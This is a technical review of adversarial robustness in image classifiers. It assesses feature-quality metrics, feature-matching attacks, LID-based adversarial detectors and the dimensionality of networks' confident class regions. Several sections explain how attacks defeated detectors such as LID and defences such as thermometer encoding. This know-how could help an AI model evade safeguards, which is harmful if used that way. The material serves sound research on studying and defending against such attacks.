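Kotyan and colleagues later revised the Amalgam scores for CIFAR-10 in a journal version of the work, *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences* (Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas, 2022). The table gives both sets of scores for undefended networks:

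| Network | DBM | AM, 2019 | AM, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 0.43 | 386 | 97 |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 474 | 116 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 660 | 417 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 658 | 315 |
| VGG-16 | 0.61 | 646 | 271 |
| Network in Network | 0.63 | 646 | 186 |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 655 | 234 |
| AllConv | 0.64 | 634 | 150 |

CapsNet, which groups its units into small vectors called capsules, has the best scores, followed by LeNet, a small design from the 1990s. Kotyan and colleagues concluded that deeper networks had gained accuracy in exchange for lower-quality features.

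### The reported link with attacks

To relate the scores to vulnerability, Kotyan and colleagues ran five attacks on the standard networks and measured the average L2 length of the perturbations for each class. Within each network, they then correlated the scores with these averages across the ten classes. A correlation for ResNet, for example, compares ten DBM values, one for each class left out, with the average perturbation lengths for those classes.

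The DBM correlations on CIFAR-10 were all negative, from −0.10 to −0.76, so classes with tighter clusters tended to need larger perturbations, as the theory predicts. But only 10 of the 40 correlations had a reported *p*-value below 0.05, and five of those came from one network, WideResNet. The 40 results are also not independent, since two of the attacks are nearly the same and gave almost identical numbers.

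The Amalgam correlations were stronger, but most had the wrong sign. Of the 40 on CIFAR-10, 37 were positive, so classes with worse scores tended to need larger perturbations. With DeepFool, the correlations for the seven networks other than CapsNet were between 0.78 and 0.96. The 2019 paper presents these figures as evidence of a strong link between good features and robustness, but doesn't address their sign.

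Three of the five attacks also have a fixed budget, so the length of their perturbations is a poor measure of the distance to the decision boundary. Only DeepFool and NewtonFool, which both search for small changes, are designed to estimate that distance.

### What else changes the scores

The Amalgam Metric sums outputs over all images instead of averaging them, so doubling the number of images doubles the score. Kotyan and colleagues used 6,000 images per class for CIFAR-10 and about 13,500 for a ten-class version of ImageNet. The ImageNet scores, 1,312 and 1,336, are about twice as high as those of the deeper CIFAR-10 networks, mainly because they sum over more images. The score also depends on the number of classes, because its formula divides by *N* − 1 and the softmax outputs for each image sum to one.

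The 2019 Amalgam scores also seem to depend heavily on how confident the standard network is. Suppose the standard network gives the true class a confidence of 0.99, and the calculation does not rescale the remaining 0.01. The other network's values for the same nine classes still add up to 1, so the difference is about 0.99 per image. Adding this up over 6,000 images and dividing by the nine classes gives 6,000 × 0.99/9 = 660, which is WideResNet's score. The paper defines the score using rescaled values, but the deeper networks' scores are what one would expect without rescaling.

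The paper's appendix supports this explanation. It compares each class's Amalgam score with how much an attack lowered confidence in the true class. With projected gradient descent (PGD), the correlations were between 0.91 and 1.00 for all eight CIFAR-10 networks. When an attack removes nearly all the confidence in the true class, the drop is about equal to the initial confidence, so classes with high initial confidence have high Amalgam scores. If images with high confidence also tend to lie farther from the boundary, this would explain why worse scores went with larger perturbations.

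The DBM also depends on confidence. If a network labels half the pandas "bear" and half "zebra", with full confidence each time, the DBM is 0.71. If the confidence falls to 0.90, with 0.05 for each of the other two classes, the DBM falls to 0.60, although every image keeps its label. Dividing all the logits by a constant can lower the confidence this way without changing any hidden feature. A network that labelled every panda "bird" with full confidence would have a perfect DBM of zero.

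Label smoothing is a training method that sets a target slightly below 1 for the true class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. In the 2019 results, it lowered ResNet's DBM from 0.64 to 0.50. The network may have learned better features, but lower confidence could also explain the drop.

CapsNet's first-place ranking is also uncertain. Its outputs usually each lie between 0 and 1 but need not sum to 1. If a CapsNet gives low values to every class for an unfamiliar object, both *H* and the spread will be small. Unless the researchers rescaled these outputs, CapsNet's scores are not comparable with those of networks that use softmax.

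### Defences and the journal version

Kotyan and colleagues also found better scores for several defended networks and concluded that the defences increase robustness by improving the features. One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence lowered the 2019 Amalgam score of every network except CapsNet.

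By then, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had shown that thermometer encoding offers almost no protection. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept the real encoding when running the network forward but used a smooth approximation to compute gradients. At a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50 percent under the designers' own attack and zero under the new one. When the network also had adversarial training, the new attack reduced accuracy from the published 80 percent to 30 percent, which was worse than adversarial training alone. An improved Amalgam score therefore doesn't show that a defence works.

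The 2022 version reverses the Amalgam results for both methods. On ResNet, label smoothing lowered the score from 655 to 539 in 2019 but raised it from 234 to 593 in 2022. Thermometer encoding lowered it slightly in 2019 and more than doubled it in 2022. One likely reason for the label smoothing result is that it trains the standard network to give all wrong classes similar probabilities. After rescaling, the network's outputs for a cat may no longer be higher for "dog" than for "truck", which would make them a poor standard for comparison.

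Kotyan and colleagues also changed the meaning of the metric. A low score now indicates that a network relies on features shared by many classes, while a high score indicates features specific to one class. The Amalgam scores for CIFAR-10 are new, but their correlations with the attacks match the 2019 ones to two decimal places, so the correlations were probably not recalculated. The journal version also gives two different DBM values for an undefended CapsNet, 0.43 in one table and 0.10 in another.

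The best new evidence comes from adversarial training, which has resisted attacks much better than thermometer encoding. It lowered the DBM of seven of the eight networks and the Amalgam score of seven. On ResNet, the DBM fell from 0.63 to 0.43 and the Amalgam score from 234 to 87. Some of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Adversarial training also tends to make networks less confident, which by itself lowers the DBM. A fairer test would adjust the networks to have the same average confidence on familiar images before comparing their scores.

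Raw Zero-Shot directly tests how a network responds to real objects from an unfamiliar class. Its relevance to small perturbations depends on the disputed correlations, and it doesn't test fooling images or edits that change the true class. Each network it tests is trained without one of the classes, so the scores describe a design and training method more than the particular network intended for use. Running the full procedure for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would require 1,000 extra networks.

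### Giving two different pictures the same features

A more direct test of a feature space is to look for two pictures of different things that have nearly the same features. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did this with a *source* image, such as a photograph of a dog, and a *guide* image of something else. If φ(*x*) is the list of features at a chosen layer, they searched for an image *x′* that

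minimizes ‖φ(*x′*) − φ(guide)‖², with every pixel value within 10/255 of the source.

The search ignores class labels. Most of the experiments used the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. For 100 random pairs of source and guide images, the network never gave the new image the source's label, and it gave it the guide's label in 95 percent of cases. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97 to 100 percent of cases. People still saw the source image, with no visible trace of the guide.

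Sabour and colleagues compared distances in feature space, because a decision region can be very large and a wrong label alone would not show that the features match. They divided the new image's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide, so distances of 30 and 100 give a ratio of 0.3. With a budget of 5/255, the ratio stayed above 0.8 for only 0.1 percent of pairs. At 10/255, only 8 percent of the new images were as close to their source as two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

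The new images also occupied normal positions in feature space. Sabour and colleagues compared the three training images closest to each new image with the three closest to its guide. On CaffeNet, all three matched in 71 percent of cases, and at least two matched in 95 percent. They also fitted a flat surface to the features of real images around each guide and found that the new image lay about as close to it as the real images did. A detector that rejects unusual features might therefore accept the new image.

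Matching the guide's features was harder at earlier layers and required allowing larger changes to the pixels. Pictures reconstructed from early-layer features still resembled the source, while those from later layers resembled the guide. The effect of the small pixel change thus grows as it passes through the network.

The image produced by feature matching is a sensitivity error relative to the source. Relative to the guide, it is close to the strict kind of invariance error that Jacobsen and colleagues defined. If its features matched the guide's exactly, no change to the later layers could make the network distinguish the two images.

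The match is mostly specific to one network, however. On average, other networks misclassified 54 percent of the new images, but they usually did not assign the guide's label.

### Matching features in robust networks

Adversarial training appears to make it harder to find different-looking pictures with nearly the same features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that the features of robust networks are "approximately invertible", meaning that one can recover a picture resembling the original from its features alone. If every picture with nearly the same features as a photograph of a dog looks like that dog, then no picture of a cat can have nearly the same features as that photograph.

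Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this result, because it only requires the label to stay correct within the budget. A network could meet that requirement even if its hidden features changed a lot, as long as the changes had little effect on the last layer's output. Engstrom and colleagues also found that one can visualize and edit a robust network's features directly, which suggests they correspond to visible properties of the picture.

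The metamer experiments of Feather and colleagues agree with this, but they also showed that even robust networks discard information that people use.

These studies do not give a single number for ranking robust networks. The distance ratio could serve this purpose because it stays the same when all of a network's features are multiplied by a constant. Researchers would have to use the same image pairs, pixel budget and relative layer depth for every network, and give each search enough steps.

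### Searching for both errors with one method

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, which uses the same search to look for sensitivity and invariance. It compares each candidate image with a reference image at an early stage of the network, which can be the pixels themselves, and at a single later unit, such as the output unit for "cup". Let *D* be the distance between the two images at the early stage, and *A* the change in the unit's activation.

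- To find invariance, the search makes *D* as large as possible and *A* as small as possible.
- To find sensitivity, it makes *D* as small as possible and *A* as large as possible.

Because the two goals compete, the search favours images that no other candidate beats on both, rather than combining the goals into one score. Suppose the search is for invariance and three candidates have (*D*, *A*) values of (200, 5), (150, 3) and (140, 6). The third is worse than the first two on both counts. Neither of the first two beats the other on both, because (200, 5) is farther from the reference and (150, 3) preserves the activation better.

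The method searches with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers, which a separate image generator turns into a picture. The generator was trained on natural images, so the search mostly avoids images that look like television static. It can therefore miss fooling images of that kind, as well as the fine perturbations that gradient attacks use.

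In the main experiment, the researchers studied 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The reference for each unit was an artificial image that strongly activated it. The sensitivity search reduced the activation by an average of 111 percent, to below zero, with changes of L2 length 72. The invariance search reached an average distance of 271, about twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, while the activation fell by 34 percent.

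The figure of 72 does not estimate the smallest perturbation that changes a label. Gaziv and colleagues redirected most people's answers with perturbations of length only 30, using a robust network's gradients. The Stretch-and-Squeeze perturbations had to silence a unit completely, which is harder, and were found without gradients. A drop of 34 percent also leaves some doubt about invariance, because another class's logit might then exceed the one under study.

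The type of invariance depended on where the method measured *D*. When it measured *D* on pixels, the images differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast. Measuring *D* at a middle layer produced changes in texture and colour, and measuring it at a late layer produced changes in pose or the number of objects.

The researchers then asked 25 people to sort invariant images into 12 classes. People recognized images from the robust network more often than those from an ordinary one at all three stages. Recognition of the robust network's images was best when *D* was a pixel distance and got worse at later layers, while recognition of the ordinary network's images improved, so the robust network's advantage shrank.

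A test that only changes pixels could therefore exaggerate how closely a robust network's features match human perception. But the result may not apply to all adversarial training. For networks trained for L-infinity robustness, other networks recognized the late-layer images at least as well as the pixel-level ones. The researchers did not repeat that comparison with people.

### The number of dimensions around an image

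Other tests examine the points nearest an image in feature space. If points fill an *m*-dimensional ball evenly, the number within a distance *r* grows in proportion to *r*ᵐ. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. Reversing this calculation gives an estimate of the number of dimensions from the distances between an image and its neighbours.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used this estimate, called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), to detect adversarial images. If *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the distances from an image to its *k* nearest neighbours, from closest to farthest, then

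LID = −1 / [ the average of ln(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ) over the *k* neighbours ].

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm of each distance divided by the largest is −0.592, and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.080 and the LID is about 12.5. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. LID describes the surroundings of one image, not the whole region that a network assigns to a class.

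Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Ordinary images lie near a surface with relatively few dimensions, while a perturbation can change every pixel and move an image off that surface. The neighbours of an adversarial image are also likely to come from several classes, which together spread over more dimensions than one class does.

Their detector calculates the LID at every layer, using the 20 nearest neighbours among 100 normal training images on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier then learns from these values to separate adversarial images from normal and randomly noisy ones. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, compared with detectors that use the density of nearby features or the disagreement between runs with random units switched off:

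| Attack | Density | Disagreement | LID | LID trained only on fast gradient images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 64.9% | 70.5% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Iterative, stopping at the first wrong label | 68.4% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Iterative, fixed number of steps | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| JSMA, which alters a few pixels | 85.8% | 87.4% | 95.9% | 89.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.4% | 91.4% | 98.9% | 93.3% |

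A detector trained on the simplest attack also detected the others, as the last column shows, which suggests that different attacks leave similar traces. Ma and colleagues also modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to minimize the LID along with its usual objective. The modified attack failed on 100 percent of CIFAR-10 images when the detector used all layers and on 95.7 percent when it used only the logits.

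### Attacks that defeated the dimension test

That failure came from the search. The LID depends on which training images are closest, and these change as the attack alters the image, so a gradient calculated for the current neighbours can point in the wrong direction. *Obfuscated Gradients* also notes that the attack could make perturbations of any size, so it should always have succeeded eventually, and its 100 percent failure rate was a sign that it had become stuck.

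Athalye and colleagues defeated the detector without including it in their attack. They continued each search past the boundary until the network assigned high confidence to the wrong class. With an L-infinity budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2 percent. The detector accepted 97 percent of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98 percent of unaltered test images.

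Ma and colleagues trained and tested their detector on images from a Carlini-Wagner attack that stops soon after crossing the boundary. Such an image may have neighbours from both sides, which would raise its LID. An image deep inside the wrong class's region may, like an ordinary image, have neighbours mostly from one class. High LID would then indicate that an image is near a boundary rather than that it is adversarial.

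Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested whether more suitable training would solve the problem. They trained a separate detector for each level of attack confidence, which is the amount by which the Carlini-Wagner attack requires the wrong class's logit to lead. On CIFAR-10, these detectors caught 89 percent of adversarial images with no required lead, 65 percent with a lead of 10, and about 40 percent with a lead of 40. Training one detector on all the levels together did not help, as it caught less than half of the images at every level.

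They also made adversarial images on one network and used them against another, as an attacker without access to the target might do. The detectors caught only 1 to 23 percent of these images on CIFAR-10, but most of the images did not fool the target network, so missing them did little harm. In the case with 1 percent detection, the network still labelled 96 percent of the images correctly.

On MNIST, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalizes the L1 length of the perturbation fooled the target network on 98 percent of digits at the highest confidence level. The detector caught 31 percent of these digits, even though Lu and colleagues had trained it on the same attack at the same level.

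LID therefore applies to small perturbations, mainly those that end close to the boundary. The paper that introduced it reports no tests on fooling images or invariance errors. LID also measures individual images, so a good detection score does not show that the network itself is hard to fool.

### Predicting vulnerability in new networks

A score that predicts vulnerability should work on networks that were not used to design it. To test this, researchers would fix the formula and the layer in advance, calculate the score for a varied group of new networks, and compare how it ranks them with results from strong attacks. None of these feature tests has passed such a check.

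The correlations are calculated within each network, but the Raw Zero-Shot data also allow a rough comparison between networks. LeNet ranked second of eight on both metrics but had the smallest average distance under both DeepFool (0.52, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and NewtonFool (0.19). CapsNet had by far the largest distance under NewtonFool (6.6) but the second smallest under DeepFool (1.0). Because the ranking of networks by distance changes this much with the attack, it can't confirm that either metric predicts robustness.

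The attacks were also weak. PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on only about half the images for ResNet and DenseNet, whereas strong attacks at that budget fool undefended networks almost every time. For every network except CapsNet, DeepFool's average distance was also larger than NewtonFool's, usually by a factor of about nine. The true robustness ranking of the eight networks is therefore unknown, and the metrics might perform better in a new comparison with better attacks.

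Feature matching worked on six networks trained on photographs of objects or scenes, so the weakness is not unique to CaffeNet. But it succeeded almost every time on all six, which leaves little variation in success rate to predict. Stretch-and-Squeeze found several trends that recurred across ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. It also compared how well people and other networks recognized the images, but did not test whether the results predict robust accuracy.

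The metamer study by Feather and colleagues comes closest to a proper test. But how well people recognized a network's metamers mostly reflected whether the network had been adversarially trained, which its developers would already know.

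## Measuring the dimension of the region a network assigns to a class

Small perturbations and fooling images may have a single cause. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli argue that the images a network confidently labels "cat" extend through almost all of image space. This set would include images that look like static and pass close to every photograph of anything else. They call it the network's *perceptual manifold* for the class. For CIFAR-10 networks, it contains every image that the network assigns to the class with at least 90 percent confidence.

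The argument depends on how many dimensions the set has, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction had ten distinguishable positions, a set with 10 dimensions could hold 10¹⁰ images and one with 3,060 dimensions could hold 10³⁰⁶⁰. If the set of images that people recognize as cats has few dimensions and the network's set has thousands, almost none of the images the network classifies as cats would be cats.

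### Sampling the set

Nobody can list all the images in such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled it:

1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the network's confidence in the chosen class, and take a step in that direction.
3. Move any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until the confidence reaches 90 percent, then keep the image.

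Nguyen and colleagues had made fooling images in much the same way, starting from an average photograph. Here, the researchers ran the search up to a million times per class and studied the shape of the resulting cloud of points. They left out networks that mask their gradients, for which sampling would have been much slower.

### Two ways to count dimensions

The first estimate, the *participation ratio*, uses the variances of the cloud along its main perpendicular directions. These are the eigenvalues λ of its covariance matrix, and

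participation ratio = (the sum of all λ)² / (the sum of all λ²).

If the eigenvalues are (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 4²/4 = 4. If they are (10, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 13²/103 = 1.64, because one direction dominates. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. Adding a very small eigenvalue hardly changes the ratio, although it would raise a strict count by one.

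A set can therefore have a low participation ratio without being flat. A 3,072-dimensional box with 10 sides of length 1 and 3,062 sides of length 0.1 has width in every direction, but its participation ratio is only 160.

The other estimate uses only the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d’Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which takes the ratio μ of the second distance to the first. If the points around a sample fill *d* dimensions evenly, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second, so the chance that μ exceeds a value *m* is *m*⁻ᵈ. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of samples, but in ten dimensions this happens for only about one sample in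 1,000.

To estimate *d*, the method sorts the ratios and fits a straight line through the origin to

−ln(share of samples with a ratio above μ) = *d* · ln μ.

With 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined, the estimate was 14.09.

The method needs samples dense enough that a point's second-nearest neighbour is close to it. The number required grows exponentially with dimension. In 100 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 10³⁰ times as many samples. Salvatore and colleagues found that their estimates for networks kept rising with the logarithm of the sample size, with no sign of levelling off at a million samples, so they treat the estimates as lower bounds.

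### Networks compared with photographs

The table gives approximate results for a typical class. The photographs are real images of that class.

| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 24 |
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,060 of 3,072 | – |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs | 20 | – |
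| Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – |

For ImageNet, the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 80 percent.

They also tested CLIP with phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", and estimated about 135,000 dimensions for the regions it assigned to them. As a control, they used the nonsense phrase "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and the search still found images that CLIP confidently matched to it. The images found for both kinds of phrase looked like noise.

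Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and a group of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. A few samples from the most robust networks were also recognizable. In samples from a network with 71 percent robust accuracy, people could make out a horse, a dog and a deer, whose classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In samples from another network, with 60 percent robust accuracy, they could make out a dog and a horse, whose classes had ratios of 307 and 289. Samples from the robust ImageNet networks showed textures and parts of objects.

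The paper's two-nearest-neighbour figures for these recognizable classes range from 289 to 2,183. They are hard to reconcile with the estimate of about 150 for the most robust networks, or with 470 for a class whose participation ratio is 3,016, so the participation ratios are better evidence.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions in which the set and photographs vary. Even for the most robust networks, these directions overlapped little more than random ones would, so a lower dimension didn't mean that the set varied in the same ways as photographs.

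### The ellipsoid model

To show why dimension should affect distance, the paper models the set as a *d*-dimensional solid ellipsoid in a *D*-dimensional space. The starting image and the ellipsoid's centre are both random points within the pixel range. Each has a variance of 1/12 per pixel value, so the squared difference between them averages 1/6 per value.

In the *D* − *d* directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, the whole gap remains. In the other *d* directions, the gap has a length of about √(*d*/6), and the ellipsoid's typical radius *R* covers some or all of it. This gives

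squared distance ≈ (*D* − *d*)/6 + [the larger of 0 and √(*d*/6) − *R*]².

For a CIFAR-10 set with 10 dimensions, the first term is 3,062/6 = 510 and the second is at most 1.7. With all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − *R*)², so the result depends only on the radius *R*. A radius of 22.6 or more gives a distance of zero. A radius of 16, which would make the ellipsoid about as spread out as random noise, gives 44, and a radius of 1 gives 468. A set that extends in every direction can therefore be almost as far away as one with 10 dimensions.

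The measured squared distances ran from almost zero for the networks with the highest dimensions to about 600 for those with the lowest. This trend agrees with the model, but 600 exceeds the model's maximum of *D*/6, or 512. Part of the excess may come from the search, which doesn't always find the closest confident image. The samples also contain many extreme pixel values, and an image made only of zeros and ones would have a squared distance of about 1,024 from random noise.

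### What the samples keep from the noise

Because every sample starts as noise, a high dimension may come from the starting points. Random CIFAR-10-sized images have a total variance of 256, spread evenly over 3,072 directions. If the search moves each image by an L2 distance of at most 1, the participation ratio of the results can't fall below about 2,750, whatever the shape of the class region. The distance and dimension measurements are therefore not independent for undefended networks, where the search moves images so little that a high dimension is almost guaranteed.

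The reported values are also what unaltered noise would give. Chun and colleagues show that a finite sample lowers the participation ratio. When every pixel value is observed, the approximate relation is

1/estimate = 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true ratio).

For a million images of pure noise, this gives 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. The variances along the main directions of the undefended CIFAR-10 network's samples cluster around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 0.083.

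A set can pass close to every image without filling the space. For example, the set of all images that a computer can store consists of separate points, so it has no volume and a dimension of zero. But rounding a random image to the nearest storable one moves it by an L2 distance of only about 0.06, and a million images made this way would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, the same as the noise.

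The sets can't all have a large volume either. A network can have 90 percent confidence in only one class at a time, so the ten CIFAR-10 sets don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space. The share may be far smaller near a photograph. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that adversarial images must occupy very little volume there, because otherwise a few random perturbations would produce one.

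Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the class "truck", starting from photographs instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely followed them across networks. This is a useful control for distance, but they didn't report the dimension of the samples that started from photographs.

An informal online reply describes the missing experiment, in which the searches started from images that were each a single uniform colour. The resulting samples had a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. Three numbers specify a colour, so these samples too seem to have kept the dimension of their starting points. The author takes the 3 as a sign of how much the method depends on where it starts, not as the true dimension.

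But the starting noise can't explain the results for robust networks. Moving far doesn't by itself lower the participation ratio, since shifting every image by the same amount changes the cloud's position but not its shape. To bring the ratio down from 3,072 to 250, the search must replace most of the noise with patterns that the samples share. The drop therefore reflects a real difference between robust and undefended networks, even if we can infer little about the shape of an undefended network's set from its ratio of 3,060.

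### Random slices through image space

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had earlier found a high dimension by starting from a training image of another class instead of noise. They chose a few random directions and searched only among images reachable from the starting image by combining those directions. They then increased the number of directions until the search typically found an image that the network assigned to the target class with 50 percent confidence.

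The method relies on a rule about how flat shapes intersect. In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane usually meet because their dimensions add up to three, while two lines usually miss each other. Similarly, if a slice needs at least *k* dimensions to meet a set in *D*-dimensional space, the set has about *D* − *k* dimensions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose inputs have 3,072 dimensions, slices of far fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to meet the region for any class, so each region has more than 3,000 dimensions. The regions for a vision transformer also had very high dimensions.

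This is better evidence than a cloud of altered noise, but it also combines dimension with size and distance. The method measures how wide the set appears from the starting image. A solid ball has all 3,072 dimensions, but the method estimates only about 768 if the ball's centre is two radii from the starting image. A result above 3,000 means that a network's confident images surround a typical photograph in almost every direction. That is close to what the single-cause hypothesis requires, although it doesn't show how much of the space those images fill.

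### Photographs as a stand-in for human perception

The comparison with people uses the dimension of real photographs, which is about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class. But people also recognize drawings, badly printed pictures and photographs covered in static, which may not be in the dataset. People also still see a cat when a cat picture has noise too faint to notice, whatever direction the noise takes, so the set of images they recognize as cats strictly has all 3,072 dimensions.

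Faint noise hardly affects the participation ratio, but it can change a dimension estimate based on close neighbours. Facco and colleagues sampled a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2, the correct value. With more points, the neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose.

Stronger noise raises the participation ratio too. Suppose someone shrinks ImageNet photographs of one class to half their height and width and surrounds each with random static. People would still recognize the object. If the photographs vary equally in 20 directions, with an average variance of 0.05 per pixel value, the participation ratio rises from 20 to about 700. In the online reply, the same idea gave about 250 with both estimators, the level of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks.

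The figure for the photographs is also in some doubt. In 2022, Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, 26 times the 2026 estimate of 10, although Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match real photographs on this measure. But the 2022 paper also found that 98 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in a class, which means the participation ratio can't be higher than 98/0.9², or 121. The estimate of 10 is within this limit, but the value of 260 is either an error or the result of a different calculation.

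The search reliably turns static into images that an undefended network confidently classifies as a cat, though they still look like static to a person. This gap between people and networks is clear without an exact number, but the photographs can't establish how much larger the network's set of cat images is than a person's.

### Does high dimension cause vulnerability?

All 18 networks already existed, and the researchers did not change the dimension of any of them to test the effect on its robust accuracy. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other.

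Confidence is likely to confound this measurement, as it did the Davies-Bouldin Metric. With two classes, 90 percent confidence requires a gap of 2.2 between the logits. If all the logits are halved, the original gap has to be 4.4. Halving changes no labels and leaves every adversarial example in place, but it shrinks the set of confident images, so the search must go further to reach it. On ImageNet, robust networks typically give photographs they label correctly a confidence of 60 to 70 percent, compared with 85 percent or more for undefended networks. With a threshold of 80 percent, the set for a robust network's class therefore leaves out many photographs that the network labels correctly. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold to include the same share of real photographs.

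Robust accuracy can also rise a long way with little change in dimension. One of the 18 networks had 43 percent robust accuracy, but its participation ratio for "frog" was 3,016, almost the same as for an undefended network. Its lowest participation ratio was 1,397, for "dog". If dimension controls vulnerability, attacks should make this network misclassify other animals as frogs more easily than as dogs. Comparing classes within one network would avoid many of the differences in design and training between networks.

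The average distance to a confident image of a given class can be large even when adversarial examples are close. A squared distance of 600 is an L2 length of about 24, and in the "truck" experiment photographs were only slightly closer than noise. Yet even the network with 71 percent robust accuracy misclassifies 29 percent of test images when an attack can change each value by up to 8/255, an L2 length of at most 1.74. An attack only needs to reach the nearest boundary with any other class, where confidence can be well below 90 percent.

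The 2022 study found the opposite trend for other kinds of robustness. Fort and colleagues trained networks of 11 widths, each from 15 random starts. Those with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to random noise and to 15 common types of image damage, applied only at test time. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension. When they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it couldn't generalize at all, the dimension fell.

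These results are compatible with the later ones, because resisting random noise is different from resisting an attack, and the two studies measure dimension differently. A network may need a broad region around each class to handle ordinary variation, while adversarial training removes the parts that extend towards other classes. If so, whether a lower dimension is an improvement would depend on which directions the region loses.

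Averaging the outputs of several networks could help to separate cause from correlation. Fort and colleagues found that averaging improved accuracy and lowered the dimension without adversarial training. The number of dimensions lost was roughly proportional to the number of networks, at least for small groups. They didn't measure accuracy under attack. If that accuracy stayed low as the dimension fell, the single-cause hypothesis would need another explanation for the robust networks.

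### Boundaries around real photographs

Other researchers start from correctly labelled photographs and count the directions in which a wrong label is close. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest perturbation that changed a photograph's label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using networks with and without adversarial training.

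The distance to the boundary grew slowly as the researchers added directions. It was usually not much greater along random combinations of those directions, although they could count only crossings that stayed within the pixel range. For the ordinary network, at least 40 percent of the combinations they tried had such a crossing. That network's perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while those for the adversarially trained network became noticeable at about the twentieth.

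With ten classes and flat boundaries, this search would find at most nine directions, because moving at right angles to all nine would leave every difference between logits unchanged. It found 50, which shows that the boundaries curve around the photograph. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further from it and made them flatter, and had more effect than the network's design or accuracy.

This result supports the idea that wrong labels occupy broad regions near ordinary images, and it doesn't depend on starting from noise. But 50 directions are fewer than 2 percent of the 3,072 available, and the researchers stopped there because testing more would have taken too much computation. The result is compatible with sets of a few hundred dimensions or of 3,000.

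The hypothesis also implies that every class is close to every image, so forcing a particular wrong label shouldn't be much harder than forcing any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, using the same photographs at several resolutions. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly larger perturbations, and the difference shrank as resolution increased. Both kinds of attack became easier at higher resolutions.

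At the same time, the photographs of each class occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space, which should in principle leave more room for a robust classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether attacks get easier because of how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or because of how the networks work. They didn't measure the dimension of the networks' confident sets. Measuring it at each resolution would show whether those sets spread out as the photographs become more concentrated.
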